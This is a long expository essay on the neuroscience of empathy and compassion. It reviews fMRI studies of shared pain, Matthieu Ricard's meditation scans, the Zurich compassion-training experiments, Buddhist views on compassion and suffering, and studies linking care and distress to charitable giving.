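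Braunstein and colleagues say that the placebo studies they build on all come from their own laboratory in Vienna and need independent replication. A related 2020 study from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Placebo Effect on Modulating Empathic Pain*, found that a placebo reduced the response to others' pain in the posterior insula. This is odd, because the 2004 experiment found that region active only for the women's own pain. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* (Hartmann, Riva and colleagues, 2021), a Vienna study that used pictures, did not find a specifically sensory effect.

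### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Both sides may be right, but about different people. Perhaps a quarter of the population say they feel actual pain when they see someone else hurt. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, compared 40 students who reported such pain with 25 who did not. In the scanner, an arrow showed whether the student or the experimenter would get a shock, and one, two or three lightning bolts showed how strong it would be. The experimenter's shocks were fake, though most students tended to believe they were real.

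The researchers trained software to tell pain from no pain using activity in the students' brains. When trained on the students' own shocks, it could also tell when the experimenter was supposedly in pain, from activity in either the middle cingulate on both sides or the right insula. It was less accurate at distinguishing the students' own shocks from the experimenter's in students who feel others' pain, which suggests that their responses to the two are more alike.

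In the same experiment, however, software trained on the experimenter's shocks couldn't recognise those shocks, and ordinary brain maps showed a response to how much pain she was in only in the visual areas. If a stranger's pain produces only a faint signal, software might learn to recognise it better from the much stronger response to one's own pain. But the lightning bolts were the same for both people, so the software may have been detecting alertness to a warning sign.

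Two other recent studies also found some shared brain patterns. *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses after meditation training*, published in 2026, found similar patterns in the anterior insula and the cingulate when 54 people felt pain and when they watched a stranger in pain. Sun, Petre and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain*, scanned nine people for more than seven hours each. Imagined and felt pain shared patterns across much of the brain, but imagining pain in a particular part of the body did not reliably reproduce the pattern for felt pain there. Tor Wager, the senior researcher on both this study and Krishnan's, has now found both shared and separate patterns, although imagining pain isn't the same as empathising with someone.

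Most of this fits a modest version of the shared-network account. Felt and observed pain probably share an unpleasant, attention-grabbing component, and people's own pain seems to influence how strongly they react to someone else's. Most people probably don't literally feel another's pain in their own pain circuits. On this modest account, researchers also can't use activity in the network to tell affective empathy from empathic distress. A woman who shares her partner's suffering and one who just wants the experiment to end could both have a very active anterior insula.

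### Unfair players and rival fans

The network's response also depends on who is suffering. In 2006, Singer and her colleagues had 16 men and 16 women play a game for money with two actors, one of whom played fairly and the other selfishly. They then scanned the volunteers' brains while the actors received painful shocks. Both men and women responded to the fair player's pain in the anterior insula and anterior cingulate. The response to the unfair player's pain was significantly weaker only in the men, who also showed reward-related activity linked to a desire for revenge.

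In an interview for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Feeling Others' Pain* (2013), Singer said that unfairness or being outside "our tribe" can easily block empathy in all of us. The 2006 experiment doesn't show that unfairness has this effect in women, but it included only 16 women and could easily have missed a smaller drop.

Group membership has a similar effect. Azevedo and colleagues found that people with stronger implicit racial bias (bias in their automatic attitudes) had a larger difference in left anterior insula response between seeing someone of their own race in pain and seeing someone of another race in pain.

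In a 2010 experiment, Grit Hein, Singer and others linked such differences to helping. They scanned 16 male football fans while the men watched a fan of their own team and a fan of a rival team receive painful shocks. For each fan, the men could then take half of his pain themselves, watch a football video instead, or keep watching him suffer. The video gave them an easy escape, like the one Batson had offered in the Elaine experiments.

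The men whose anterior insula responded more strongly to their fellow fan's pain were more likely to take some of that pain themselves. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, together with a low opinion of the rival, best predicted that they would not help him. The sample is too small to show how strong these relationships are. The men who reported more empathic concern for their fellow fan also helped him more, so their willingness to take his shocks may have come from compassion as much as from sharing his pain.

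## Training the same people first in empathy and then in compassion

The football fans may have shared a fellow fan's pain and felt concern for him at the same time, and a brain scan can't easily separate two responses that occur together. Singer needed someone who could produce either response on request. In 2007 she began working with Matthieu Ricard, a former molecular biologist who had become a Buddhist monk and meditated for decades.

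### A monk in the scanner

They ran the scans in Rainer Goebel's laboratory in Maastricht, which had developed a way to track changes in brain activity in real time. Ricard (2015), in *From Empathy to Compassion in a Neuroscience Laboratory*, describes himself as "collaborator and guinea pig". His task was to produce states such as happiness, anger, disgust and compassion at 30%, 60% or 90% intensity.

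To generate compassion, Ricard might imagine starving and neglected children in an orphanage he had seen in a documentary the day before. According to Singer, activity rose in regions that usually respond to reward and pleasant feelings, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, and in the middle part of the insula. The empathy-for-pain network did not show its usual response. Ricard reported concern, love, warmth and a strong wish for the children's suffering to end, but he did not report sharing that suffering.

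When Singer asked Ricard only to share the children's pain, his anterior insula and middle cingulate became active. He reported a great deal of distress, which eased only when he went back to compassion. In *meditation for emotional balance*, he recalls alternating about twenty times between empathy and neutral rest. In the Mind & Life Podcast episode *Matthieu Ricard* (2023), he described empathy as the effect other people's suffering has on you, and compassion as "completely turned to the other".

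Ricard is only one person, and he is not neutral. He believes that love and compassion cause no fatigue, and he later co-authored one of the main studies of the difference between empathy and compassion. He couldn't easily have chosen which parts of his brain responded, but that activity doesn't show what he felt, because the nucleus accumbens also responded in the men who watched an unfair player suffer and wanted revenge. The claim that Ricard felt compassion therefore rests mainly on his own description.

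*Functional Neural Plasticity and Associated Changes in Positive Affect After Compassion Training* (Klimecki, Leiberg and colleagues, 2013) gives more detail about an unnamed expert who had practised daily for more than 35 years. Singer cites this paper for the Ricard scans. Over three days and 15 scanning sessions, the man practised three kinds of compassion meditation. In all three, strong compassion produced more activity than weak compassion in parts of the striatum and in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that tracks how pleasant something is. This comparison is useful because he did the same exercise both times and only the strength of the feeling changed.

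Richard Davidson's laboratory in Wisconsin ran a larger study of experts, *Regulation of the Neural Circuitry of Emotion by Compassion Meditation* (Lutz, Brefczynski-Lewis and colleagues, 2008). The researchers played recordings of distressed, neutral and happy human voices to 15 expert meditators and 15 novices, both while the listeners practised compassion and while they rested. *Study Shows Compassion Meditation Changes the Brain*, from the Center for Healthy Minds, explains that the novices learned the practice by first wishing loved ones well and later extending the wish to all beings, without thinking of anyone in particular.

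Lutz and his colleagues expected compassion to make people respond more to sounds of distress, and in the compassionate state, the experts' middle insula did respond more strongly than the novices' did. So the experts were probably not protecting themselves by tuning the sounds out. But people who choose to spend thousands of hours on compassion meditation may have been unusually responsive to distress before they started. To find out what the practice itself does, researchers have to teach it to beginners.

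### A week of kind wishes

Klimecki and her colleagues did this in Zurich with women aged 18 to 35. They trained 28 women in compassion and 30 in a memory technique, and scanned them before and after.

In the scanner, the women watched silent clips lasting 10 to 18 seconds, taken from news footage and documentaries. Twelve clips showed people in distress, such as a woman crying after an earthquake, and twelve showed people doing everyday things like walking or talking. After each clip, the women rated their empathy, positive feelings and negative feelings from 0 to 10. The researchers prepared three matched sets of clips so nobody saw the same one twice.

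The compassion group attended a six-hour course with an experienced meditation teacher. Participants pictured someone they loved, such as a child, and tried to strengthen their feelings of warmth and care. They then extended these feelings to themselves, a friend, someone they felt neutral about, someone they found difficult and finally all human beings. The wishes they practised included "May you be happy" and "May you be healthy" (Klimecki and Singer, 2017, *The Compassionate Brain*). After the course, they attended evening classes and practised at home. The whole training took about a week.

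The memory group was an active control group, with a course of the same length and a similar structure. Its members learned the method of loci, in which a person remembers a list by picturing its items along an imagined route. To remember milk and a carrot, a woman might picture Zurich airport flooded with milk and a carrot singing on the stage of the opera house. Both groups sat quietly and formed vivid mental pictures, but only the pictures used in the empathy and compassion training involved caring about someone.

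After compassion training, positive feelings rose during both kinds of clip. By the end, the compassion group's ratings of positive feelings were about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the memory group's. The researchers had also predicted that negative feelings would fall, but those feelings didn't change. Participants still felt bad about the woman crying after the earthquake, but they now also felt some warmth.

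This fits an earlier trial of loving-kindness meditation with 139 working adults, in which seven weeks of practice increased daily positive emotions but had no significant effect on negative ones (described in Zeng, Chio and colleagues, 2017, *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes*).

During the distressing clips, brain activity increased more in the compassion group than in the memory group in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the putamen and pallidum (two structures deep in the brain), and a dopamine-rich region of the midbrain. Earlier studies had linked these areas to reward, romantic love and mothers' love for their babies. The researchers looked for changes only in regions identified by two previous training experiments, with 46 beginners. This made chance findings less likely, but the researchers could have missed changes elsewhere.

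The empathy ratings are harder to interpret. Before compassion training, women who reported more empathy also reported more negative feeling, with a correlation of 0.69, but afterwards the correlation was only 0.15. Klimecki and her colleagues suggest that the women had come to see empathy as warm rather than painful. They may well be right, but then the word on the rating scale no longer referred to the same feeling. The women also did not rate their compassion or wish to help after each clip, so the scans can't be matched to that wish, which distinguishes compassion from a good mood.

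### From "I share your pain" to "May you be happy"

The next study added a week of empathy training before the compassion training. *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training* (Klimecki, Leiberg, Ricard and colleagues, 2014) compared 25 women who did both with 28 who did two weeks of memory training. The researchers scanned everyone at the start, after the first week and after the second.

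During the empathy week, the women imagined a series of people and tried to feel each person's suffering as if it were their own, using sentences such as "I share your pain" and "I feel your suffering". The second week was similar to the 2013 compassion training, except that the women also directed kindness at people who were suffering. Each week began with a full day of training, followed by one-hour evening sessions and practice at home.

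The table compares the results with those of the earlier study. In each case the memory group did not show the same changes.

| Training | Change in feelings while watching | Regions that became more active |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion (2013) | Positive feelings rose; negative feelings did not change | Medial orbitofrontal cortex, putamen, pallidum, midbrain |
| Empathy (2014, first week) | Negative feelings rose | Anterior insula, anterior middle cingulate cortex |
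| Compassion (2014, second week) | Negative feelings fell back to their starting level; positive feelings rose | Medial orbitofrontal cortex, ventral striatum, front part of the anterior cingulate |

After the week of empathy training, the women felt worse even while watching clips of people going about their day. Klimecki and Singer take this as a sign that sharing too much of other people's suffering had made normal life look bleaker.

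The two studies seem to conflict on whether compassion training reduces negative feelings. The simplest explanation is that the women in the 2014 study began compassion training with negative feelings above the normal level and then returned to it, whereas the women in the 2013 study started at the normal level and stayed there. Compassion training did not bring negative feelings below their level at the start of either study, although a modest drop could easily go undetected in groups of this size.

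Compassion training may not have caused the return to normal. In 2013 the researchers encouraged the women to use their new skill while watching the clips. If the women in 2014 did the same, they were deliberately sharing pain during the second scan and had stopped by the third. Their negative feelings might have fallen just as far if they had spent the second week on memory training instead. A group that trained in empathy and then in memory would have settled this, but the study didn't include one. The rise in positive feelings is better evidence for an effect of compassion, because stopping the empathy exercise wouldn't explain why the women felt more positive than they had at the start.

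The results also depend on how researchers measure feelings. *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, a companion to the 2013 study, measured general mood with a questionnaire. Positive mood rose after both compassion and memory training, while negative mood fell only after compassion training. This is almost the reverse of the pattern in the video ratings.

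### Warmth or a cooler interpretation

Besides compassion, someone who finds suffering hard to watch can try cognitive reappraisal, which means reinterpreting a situation to change how it feels. For example, a nurse might remind herself that a patient's burn will heal and that the pain means the nerves have survived.

Haakon Engen and Singer compared reappraisal with compassion in 2015. As Klimecki and Singer describe the study, long-term Buddhist practitioners watched the same kind of clips as the Zurich beginners and either reinterpreted what they saw or practised compassion. Reappraisal reduced negative feelings the most and engaged a network at the front and sides of the brain that people use for deliberate control. Compassion increased positive feelings the most and engaged the medial orbitofrontal cortex and striatum, as it had in the beginners. It also appeared to reduce negative feelings,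 though less than reappraisal did.

The amygdala, a brain structure that responds to threats and other emotionally important things, was more active during compassion than during reappraisal. Engen and Singer concluded that compassion works by adding a positive feeling and does not need to suppress the response to suffering. The participants were experienced meditators and probably much better at compassion than at reappraisal, which could have exaggerated the difference.

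*Visual Attention to Suffering After Compassion Training* compared people trained in compassion with people trained in reappraisal. In the compassion group, those who looked longer at images of suffering had weaker responses in an area spanning the right anterior insula and the orbitofrontal cortex, while in the reappraisal group, those who looked longer had stronger responses. This supports the idea that compassion makes it easier to keep looking, but it complicates the simple view that compassion increases activity in the orbitofrontal cortex.

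### The model of two pathways

Singer and Klimecki drew these findings together in a short 2014 article, *Empathy and compassion*. In their model, an untrained person who sees someone suffer usually first shares some of the suffering, and the anterior insula and middle cingulate respond. If the sharing becomes too intense, it turns into empathic distress, which they argue can contribute to burnout over a long period. Otherwise, the person may come to feel compassion.

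In this model, compassion comes from an older system that evolved for caring for offspring and bonding with others. If so, training could help people who are already in distress by teaching them to use this other system, and they wouldn't need to become less sensitive to suffering.

In her 2025 review, Singer treats compassion as a separate pathway. She thinks that empathy usually comes first in ordinary people, but that experts like Ricard can go straight to compassion. This version of the model fits Batson's example of concern for an unconscious accident victim. It is also harder to test, because compassionate people fit it whether or not they share the other person's pain.

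The training studies support the idea that empathy and compassion exercises produce different feelings and different brain activity. They provide much weaker evidence that empathy itself turns into either distress or compassion, because the researchers did not observe this change happening in a person over a few seconds. They measured average responses a week apart, after telling people which exercise to practise.

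### What the training may have trained

All the participants in both Zurich studies were women, and most were young. This could matter because the men and women in Singer's 2006 experiment seemed to respond differently to the unfair player's pain.

Zeng and colleagues also note that the 2014 study did not assign women to the two groups at random. Comparing each woman with her own earlier ratings accounts for many differences between the groups, such as a general tendency to give high scores, but not for the possibility that women in the emotion course were more easily moved by any emotional exercise.

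All 25 women trained in empathy first, so a week of kind wishes may have felt especially good after a week of sharing pain. Nobody knows whether empathy training would have raised negative feelings as much in women who already knew how to practise compassion. In the much larger ReSource project, *Differential benefits of mental training types* found that the effects on compassion depended on which training came first.

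Participants' expectations are a more serious problem. The memory course matched the compassion course in time and effort, but women who spent a week wishing people happiness had a reason to think they should feel warmer towards earthquake victims, and women who spent it memorising lists did not. The compassion group also knew which answers would make them look kind. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, tried to deal with this by giving one group a placebo and telling them it was oxytocin, a hormone that would increase their compassion. The Zurich studies had no comparable group.

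In the 2013 study, the women reported between 45 minutes and 11 hours of practice, and the amount did not predict any of the results. Zeng and colleagues found no link in the 2014 study either, and few in the 22 training programmes they reviewed. If the exercises themselves caused the changes, one might expect women who practised more to change more. But this is only weak evidence against the exercises being the cause, because people's records of home practice are unreliable and everyone in Zurich had attended the same long courses.

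The biggest problem is that the empathy training in the first week probably trained empathic distress, or something close to it. By De Vignemont and Singer's definition, an empathic person knows that the feeling comes from someone else. But the women in Zurich practised feeling other people's suffering as if it were their own. Klimecki and Singer themselves describe empathic distress in much the same way, as sharing someone's pain almost as though it were one's own.

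The 2014 study gives reasonable evidence that deliberately taking on other people's suffering feels worse than wishing them well. It doesn't show that ordinary affective empathy is harmful or naturally becomes distress. A nurse who feels a twinge when her patient winces, and knows that the pain is his, isn't deliberately taking on his suffering as the women in the study did. A fairer test would train people to notice and share a feeling while staying aware of whose it is, and then measure whether they become more distressed, more compassionate or neither.

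A similar doubt applies to the second week. Most of the exercise was loving-kindness meditation, which Klimecki and her colleagues acknowledge is not quite the same as compassion, since one can wish happiness to someone who is already happy. People who practise warm feelings will probably report more of them and show more activity in brain regions that respond to pleasant things. That could explain why positive feelings rose during the everyday clips too.

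The Zurich team described the brain networks behind the two trainings as non-overlapping, but this may also be partly due to the exercises. *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering* cites a pooled analysis of 16 compassion studies that found consistent responses in several regions, including the anterior insula, a core part of the empathy-for-pain network.

### Can a compassionate person be free of suffering?

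Ricard's account of the orphanage raises an old question about Buddhism. Buddhist texts describe nirvāṇa, the goal of Buddhist practice, as the end of suffering, but they also say that people who reach it have boundless compassion for all beings. The philosopher Panaïoti (2014) points out in *Are Freedom from Suffering and Boundless Compassion Contradictory Ideals?* that the two seem incompatible. If compassion means being distressed by others' suffering, and there are endlessly many suffering beings, a perfectly compassionate person ought to suffer without limit.

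One solution is to say that true compassion doesn't hurt. Panaïoti finds some support for this in early texts, where *karuṇā*, one of the words for compassion, seems to refer mainly to a desire to remove suffering. The fifth-century commentator Buddhaghosa also warned against confusing compassion with sadness. But he told people to begin with compassion for their loved ones and then extend it to people they feel neutral about and to enemies, much as the Zurich teachers did. This suggests that perfect compassion is ordinary compassion extended to more people, and ordinary compassion for a sick child usually hurts.

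Later authors writing in Sanskrit mostly accepted that even a Buddha's compassion involves suffering. Panaïoti therefore argues that nirvāṇa ends only the suffering that comes from craving, which depends on the delusion of a fixed self. This is the frustration, fear of loss and anxiety of someone who needs the world to go her way. Suffering out of compassion, by contrast, is only about the other person. It comes from openness to them rather than from a threat to oneself, and it spurs people to act instead of weakening them. The eighth-century writer Śāntideva adds that the pleasure of seeing someone helped far outweighs this suffering.

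An obvious objection is that Panaïoti's reading saves the ideal by changing it. He accepts that the reading is partly speculative and that the texts use the same word, *duḥkha*, for both kinds of suffering. His distinction is still useful because it closely resembles the one between compassion and empathic distress. For example, a nurse can be sad for her patient without wanting to escape her own sadness.

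One could also reject the puzzle's premise that compassion involves distress. Panaïoti says it does on any definition, but Keltner and Goetz's definition requires only concern and a wish for the other person's welfare. It is harder to say whether concern can be completely painless. Someone who watched a child starve and felt only pleasant warmth would seem to have missed how bad it was, even if she then did everything she could to help.

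If Ricard's report is accurate, a person can feel strong compassion for suffering children without taking on their pain. But he also reported concern, and neither his description nor the scans can establish that the experience was entirely painless. He was remembering children in a film, for short periods, in a scanner where he could do nothing for them. He was clearly not free of suffering in general, since he became very distressed when Singer asked him to share the children's pain. He seems to have a skill for moving out of distress, which is much less than the Buddhist ideal.

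The women who trained in compassion in 2013 fit Panaïoti's account of compassion better than the view that compassion is painless. They reported as much negative feeling about people in distress as before the training, along with more warmth. Klimecki and Singer think the negative feelings persisted because a compassionate person stays engaged with suffering.

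## Care and distress while hearing true stories of hardship

The women in Zurich practised each response for about a week, and Ricard had practised compassion for decades. Most people who meet someone in trouble have had no such training. If compassion and empathic distress separate only after training, the distinction may matter to meditators but hardly applies to a nurse on an ordinary shift.

In *Empathic Care and Distress*, Ashar and colleagues (2017) studied two feelings in 66 adults who had not trained in compassion meditation. "Care" was a warm wish to be close to the person who is suffering, and "distress" was an agitated, unpleasant reaction to the suffering. Care is close to compassion. Distress is only roughly the same as empathic distress, because people can be agitated about someone's suffering without being absorbed in themselves or wanting to get away.

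### Twenty-four stories and a hundred dollars

The participants lay in a scanner and listened to 24 true stories from charity websites, each about half a minute long, while looking at a photograph of the person in the story. Ashar and colleagues give an example in their later paper on a meditation trial that used the same task. In this story, Jessica's father abandoned the family, and her mother couldn't support them alone, so they moved into a homeless shelter, which provided job training and childcare. The family eventually found subsidised housing, and Jessica will finish the school year with her class.

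Participants then heard a short reminder of each story and chose how much of their own earnings, from $0 to $100, to give to a charity helping that person. Only one of the 24 choices, drawn at random, took effect, so participants had reason to treat each one as real. After the scan, they listened to the stories again and rated their care and distress from moment to moment, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Imaging Reveals Neural Roots of Caring*.

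Hearing a true story of hardship is much more like meeting a person in need than looking at photographs of injured hands is. But the researchers matched brain activity from the first hearing with feelings from the second, when listeners already knew that Jessica's family would find a home. Her story ends fairly well, as does another about a young addict who recovers and goes on to help others, so some of the warmth that people reported may have been relief or admiration.

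### Predicting a stranger's feelings from a scan

The researchers used the scans and ratings to build two brain markers, one for care and one for distress. A marker is a set of weights for points across the brain, like the patterns that Krishnan's team used for felt and observed pain. Building and testing one takes four steps:

1. The researchers take the scans of some of the participants, along with their ratings of care at each moment.
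2. Software gives every point in the brain a weight and adjusts the weights until the weighted sum of activity follows the ratings as closely as possible.
3. The researchers fix the weights and apply them to scans of people whose data the software has not seen. This produces a predicted level of care.
4. They compare the prediction with the care that those people reported.

The third step is essential because a scan contains so many points that software can nearly always find weights that fit the people it learned from, partly by matching chance patterns in their data. Those patterns won't recur in new people, so a marker that relies on them will fail. Woo, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Building better biomarkers*, recommend going further by sharing such markers so that researchers can test the same weights in other settings.

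Both of Ashar's markers worked on new people. The table compares them.

| | Care | Distress |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and reported feeling | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Regions more closely linked to this feeling than to the other | Nucleus accumbens, medial orbitofrontal cortex | Premotor cortex, somatosensory cortex |
| Other feelings that went with it | Pleasant and unpleasant ones, including happiness and sadness | Unpleasant ones: sadness, anger, fear and disgust |
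| Donations | Stronger marker response predicted larger gifts | Stronger marker response predicted larger gifts |

The marker accounted for about 35% of the variation in reported care (a correlation of 0.59) and about 40% of the variation in distress (0.63). That is impressive for predictions based on the brain activity of someone the software has never seen, but it is far from accurate enough to tell whether a particular nurse feels care or distress with a particular patient.

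Unlike most brain studies of compassion, this one also measured a competing feeling in the same people. The researchers then checked whether the care marker responds specifically to care or to any strong emotion.

The researchers asked another 200 people, who were not scanned, to rate other feelings as they listened to the stories. Medical News Today lists eight: anger, fear, surprise, positivity, negativity, happiness, sadness and disgust. The researchers could then see which feelings the stories tended to arouse when each marker was high. The distress marker was specific to negative emotion, while the care marker went with a mixture of good and bad feelings. Ashar described care as a blend of warmth and distress.

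If that is right, compassion in untrained people involves some pain, and care and distress should rise together in many of the stories, as they did in Batson's adjective ratings. The evidence for a blend is indirect, though, because the 200 listeners who rated the stories were different people from those in the scanner. Their ratings show which feelings a moment in a story tends to arouse, but not whether anyone felt happy and sad at once.

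The markers have worked less well outside the original study. When the team applied them in the later meditation trial, compassion training appeared to raise both care and distress, but neither marker differed significantly between the groups. With about 20 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

### Changing one feeling without the other

Markers show that care and distress have different correlates in the brain. If they are separate feelings, it should also be possible to change one without changing the other much.

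A simple instruction seems to partly influence whether people feel concern or distress. *Acute psychosocial stress and emotion regulation skills modulate empathic reactions to pain* describes an experiment by Lamm and colleagues in which people watched faces showing pain. Those who concentrated on the other person's feelings reported considerably more concern, while imagining themselves in that person's position led to more distress. A nurse who thinks "this must hurt him" may therefore react differently from one who thinks "imagine if that were my hand", even though both are taking his perspective.

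A scent may also reduce distress. In *Hedione Reduces Subjective Vicarious Stress*, a 2020 study of 37 people, those exposed to the scent compound hedione while watching someone go through a stressful test reported 0.84 standard deviations less distress than a comparison group. Their concern was also 0.35 standard deviations lower. That difference was not significant, but a study this small could miss a real drop of that size. Hedione may therefore reduce distress in particular, or it may make people a little less emotional overall.

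More recent work has looked at brain structure. *Neurological mechanisms of empathy for distress*, an editorial from September 2025, describes a study by Arioli and colleagues that related grey matter volume to people's emotional tendencies. Personal distress was linked to differences in the insula and amygdala, and empathic concern to differences in other regions, including the medial precuneus, towards the back of the brain. But in *Brain Structural and Functional Substrates of Personal Distress in Empathy*, Luo, Zhong and colleagues (2018) found that, among 53 students, those more prone to distress had less grey matter in a different region, the dorsal medial prefrontal cortex.

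Both studies found a structural correlate of distress, but in different parts of the brain. Neither adds much to the case that care and distress are separate feelings. Brain volume can at most reflect a lasting tendency, and if the questionnaires mostly measure composure in emergencies, as Davis's distress scale does, the brain differences may have little to do with other people's suffering.

### Do empathy and compassion use different networks?

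The Zurich team reported that empathy training and compassion training changed non-overlapping brain networks. Kim, Cunnington and Kirby (2020), cited in *Compassion As an Intervention to Attune to Universal Suffering*, give a reason to doubt that the two states are that separate. They pooled 16 functional MRI studies of compassion and looked for regions that were active more consistently than expected by chance.

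Seven brain regions were active, with the largest peaks in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate (including its dorsal part), the inferior frontal gyrus and the periaqueductal grey, a small area of the midbrain involved in pain and parental care. The anterior insula and the dorsal part of the anterior cingulate make up the empathy-for-pain network.

When Timmers and colleagues pooled studies of empathy, they found the largest clusters of activity in the anterior insula, the middle cingulate and the inferior frontal gyrus, and the midbrain was active too. These regions are so similar to those found for compassion that the two lists would be hard to tell apart without labels.

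A bigger problem for the Zurich account is that the orbitofrontal cortex did not appear in the pooled compassion results. This region became more active after compassion training in both Zurich studies, and Ashar's team linked it to care. Kim and colleagues suggest that too few of the 16 studies used loving-kindness meditation for it to show up. That may be true, but it would also mean that the region's role depends partly on which exercise people do, and that compassion as most people feel it needn't involve the region much.

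Some of the overlap probably comes from studies that were meant to measure compassion but measured something else. *The neural mediators of kindness-based meditation*, a review from 2015, argues that one of the first scanning studies of "compassion" probably evoked empathy instead. In another experiment, people adopted a compassionate stance while viewing photographs of suffering, and regions involved in reward and motivation became active. Kim and colleagues themselves found that researchers had defined compassion in three different ways. Pooling such studies would mix the two states, but someone who argues that the networks are separate can't discard every study whose result doesn't fit. They would need a rule, set in advance, for which studies count.

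The Zurich studies and the pooled analysis measured different things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an earthquake film raises activity in the anterior insula by 5 both before and after compassion training, but raises activity in the orbitofrontal cortex by 1 before training and 3 after. A map of what training changed shows only the orbitofrontal cortex. A map that compares a compassionate person watching the film with the same person watching something neutral shows both regions, and the insula more strongly. Both maps are correct. Compassion begins with noticing that someone is suffering, and the insula may respond to that regardless of what the person feels next.

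This would also explain why Ashar's results linked distress most closely to premotor and somatosensory regions, whereas in Zurich a week of sharing pain had increased activity in the anterior insula and middle cingulate. If the insula and cingulate respond about equally in care and distress, they won't stand out when the two feelings are compared.

The kind of suffering might matter as well. In *How We Know It Hurts*, Bruneau, Dufour and Saxe (2013) gave 41 people 96 stories about physical pain and emotional suffering. The brain responded differently to the two, even within regions that respond to pain in oneself and others, so one shouldn't expect Jessica's troubles to produce the same pattern of brain activity as a burned hand.

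There is direct evidence that brain regions associated with sharing others' feelings and with caring can be active together. In Morelli and Lieberman (2013), *The role of automaticity and attention in neural processes underlying empathy*, 32 people saw others who were happy, sad or anxious. They watched naturally, tried to empathise, or watched while doing another mental task. Part of the anterior insula was active in all three conditions, as was the septal area, which animal studies link to caring for offspring. According to the 2015 review, activity in the septal area during empathy tasks also predicted helping.

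It is therefore more defensible to say that empathy and compassion draw on many of the same brain regions in different proportions than to say that they use non-overlapping networks. The second claim seems wrong if it means that one network is inactive while the other is active. *Towards a neuroscience of compassion* (Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues, 2016) takes the first kind of view, treating compassion as a combination of several processes and brain systems. This view fits the overlap and still allows a marker to tell care from distress. It is also harder to refute than the claim of non-overlapping networks, since almost any two brain maps will show some difference in proportion.

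### When distress goes with giving

The donations don't fit well with the idea that distress makes people withdraw. Both markers predicted how much participants would give, so participants tended to give more to people whose stories had produced a stronger distress response in the brain.

An online study by the same group had already found this with ratings alone. In *Effects of Compassion Meditation on a Psychological Model of Charitable Donation*, Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2016) showed 200 people 16 short biographies each. A program had assembled the biographies at random from a pool of sentences. For each biography, people rated their tenderness, their distress, how blameless the person was, how much a donation would help and how similar the person was to themselves. They then donated between nothing and a dollar.

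Tenderness and distress each predicted larger donations when the researchers controlled for the other. Distress tends to come with tenderness, but that doesn't fully explain its link to donations. Similarity did not predict donations once the analysis included the other ratings, which fits Batson's view that compassion for strangers doesn't depend on their being like us. The model using all the ratings predicted a new person's donation to within 13 cents on average.

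This result resembles the hard-to-leave condition in Batson's Elaine experiments, where most of the distressed women also helped, though it seems to contradict the easy-to-leave condition, where most of them left. People in Ashar's scanner heard every story whatever they gave, and the researchers reminded them of each person just before asking for money, so they couldn't avoid any of this by refusing. Pressing a button to donate may have been the easiest way to end an unpleasant feeling.

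The studies also measured a broader kind of distress. The online participants rated how upset they were about the person's situation, and a listener can be upset *for* Jessica without focusing on their own discomfort. Ashar and colleagues also distinguish the two, suggesting that distress about someone else may lead mainly to helping, while self-focused distress leads to whichever is easier, helping or escape. Much of the distress they measured may therefore not have been empathic distress.

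Both studies also left out the people most likely to withdraw. In the online study, 69 of the original 270 volunteers gave nothing to anyone, and the researchers excluded them because their donations didn't vary. The researchers think these volunteers were mostly following a policy of not donating, since they reported feelings strong enough to make other people give. That is plausible, but some may have been upset and shut the appeals out. For the scanner study, the researchers turned away volunteers who said in advance that they would not donate. The two studies therefore provide little evidence about people whose distress stops them from giving at all.

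Whether distress leads people to help may also depend on how strong it is. Ashar and colleagues raise the possibility that moderate distress motivates helping, while too little leads to apathy and too much to avoidance. A half-minute story about a homeless shelter probably causes moderate distress in most listeners. A nurse who changes burn dressings all day may feel much more, and we can't tell from a single donation how she will behave after a year.

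*Empathic concern drives costly altruism* reports results that contrast with those of the donation studies. Participants made choices that affected another person's pain and then had to watch the result. Those who scored higher for empathic concern on Davis's questionnaire sacrificed more for the other person, while scores for personal distress were unrelated to how much people sacrificed. The two scores were also uncorrelated. But this study compares distress-prone people with calmer ones, whereas the donation studies compare one person's reactions to different stories. Someone who is easily distressed might be no more generous than other people and still give most to whoever upsets her most.

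The donation studies count against the rule that distress prevents helping. They don't refute the narrower claim from the Elaine experiments, that distress reduces helping when escape is easy, because nobody in the donation studies had an easy way out. People who give a kidney to a stranger could have avoided it by not volunteering. *Extraordinary Altruists Exhibit Enhanced Self–Other Overlap in Neural Responses to Distress* (2018) compared 25 such donors with 27 similar people who had not donated. The donors' anterior insula responded more similarly to their own pain and a stranger's, and the same was true of the fear of upcoming pain. This can't establish that sharing pain led them to donate, and overlap in the insula doesn't prove that they shared the stranger's feeling. But if responding strongly to a stranger's pain usually made people turn away, we wouldn't expect to find that response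 in kidney donors.

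## Does compassion training make people more helpful

People who give a kidney to a stranger may have been unusually kind before researchers scanned them. To learn whether compassion makes people more helpful, researchers have to increase it and observe how people then behave. Batson used an instruction or a pill to increase compassion towards one victim for a few minutes. Teachers of compassion training hope for an effect that lasts longer and extends to more people, so that someone who has practised wishing her family well will also help a stranger days later.

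The women in the Zurich brain studies only rated their feelings, so those studies can't show whether compassion training makes people more helpful. A person can feel warmly towards earthquake victims and still not offer their seat to someone on crutches. The most useful trials are therefore those in which people had to give up some money, time or comfort to help.

### A treasure hunt, an unfair offer and a pair of crutches

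Susanne Leiberg, Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer built a computer game that could pass for an ordinary treasure hunt. In *Short-Term Compassion Training Increases Prosocial Behavior in a Newly Developed Prosocial Game*, each woman steered a character through a maze towards a treasure worth half a Swiss franc. She saw a second character heading for a different treasure and believed that a player at another European institute controlled it. Red and blue gates kept falling across both paths, and each player had a few keys. If the other player ran out, the woman could open the gate with one of her own. Helping always took her time, and in some rounds there was a 25% chance that she would need the key herself later. The instructions were about winning money and did not mention helping.

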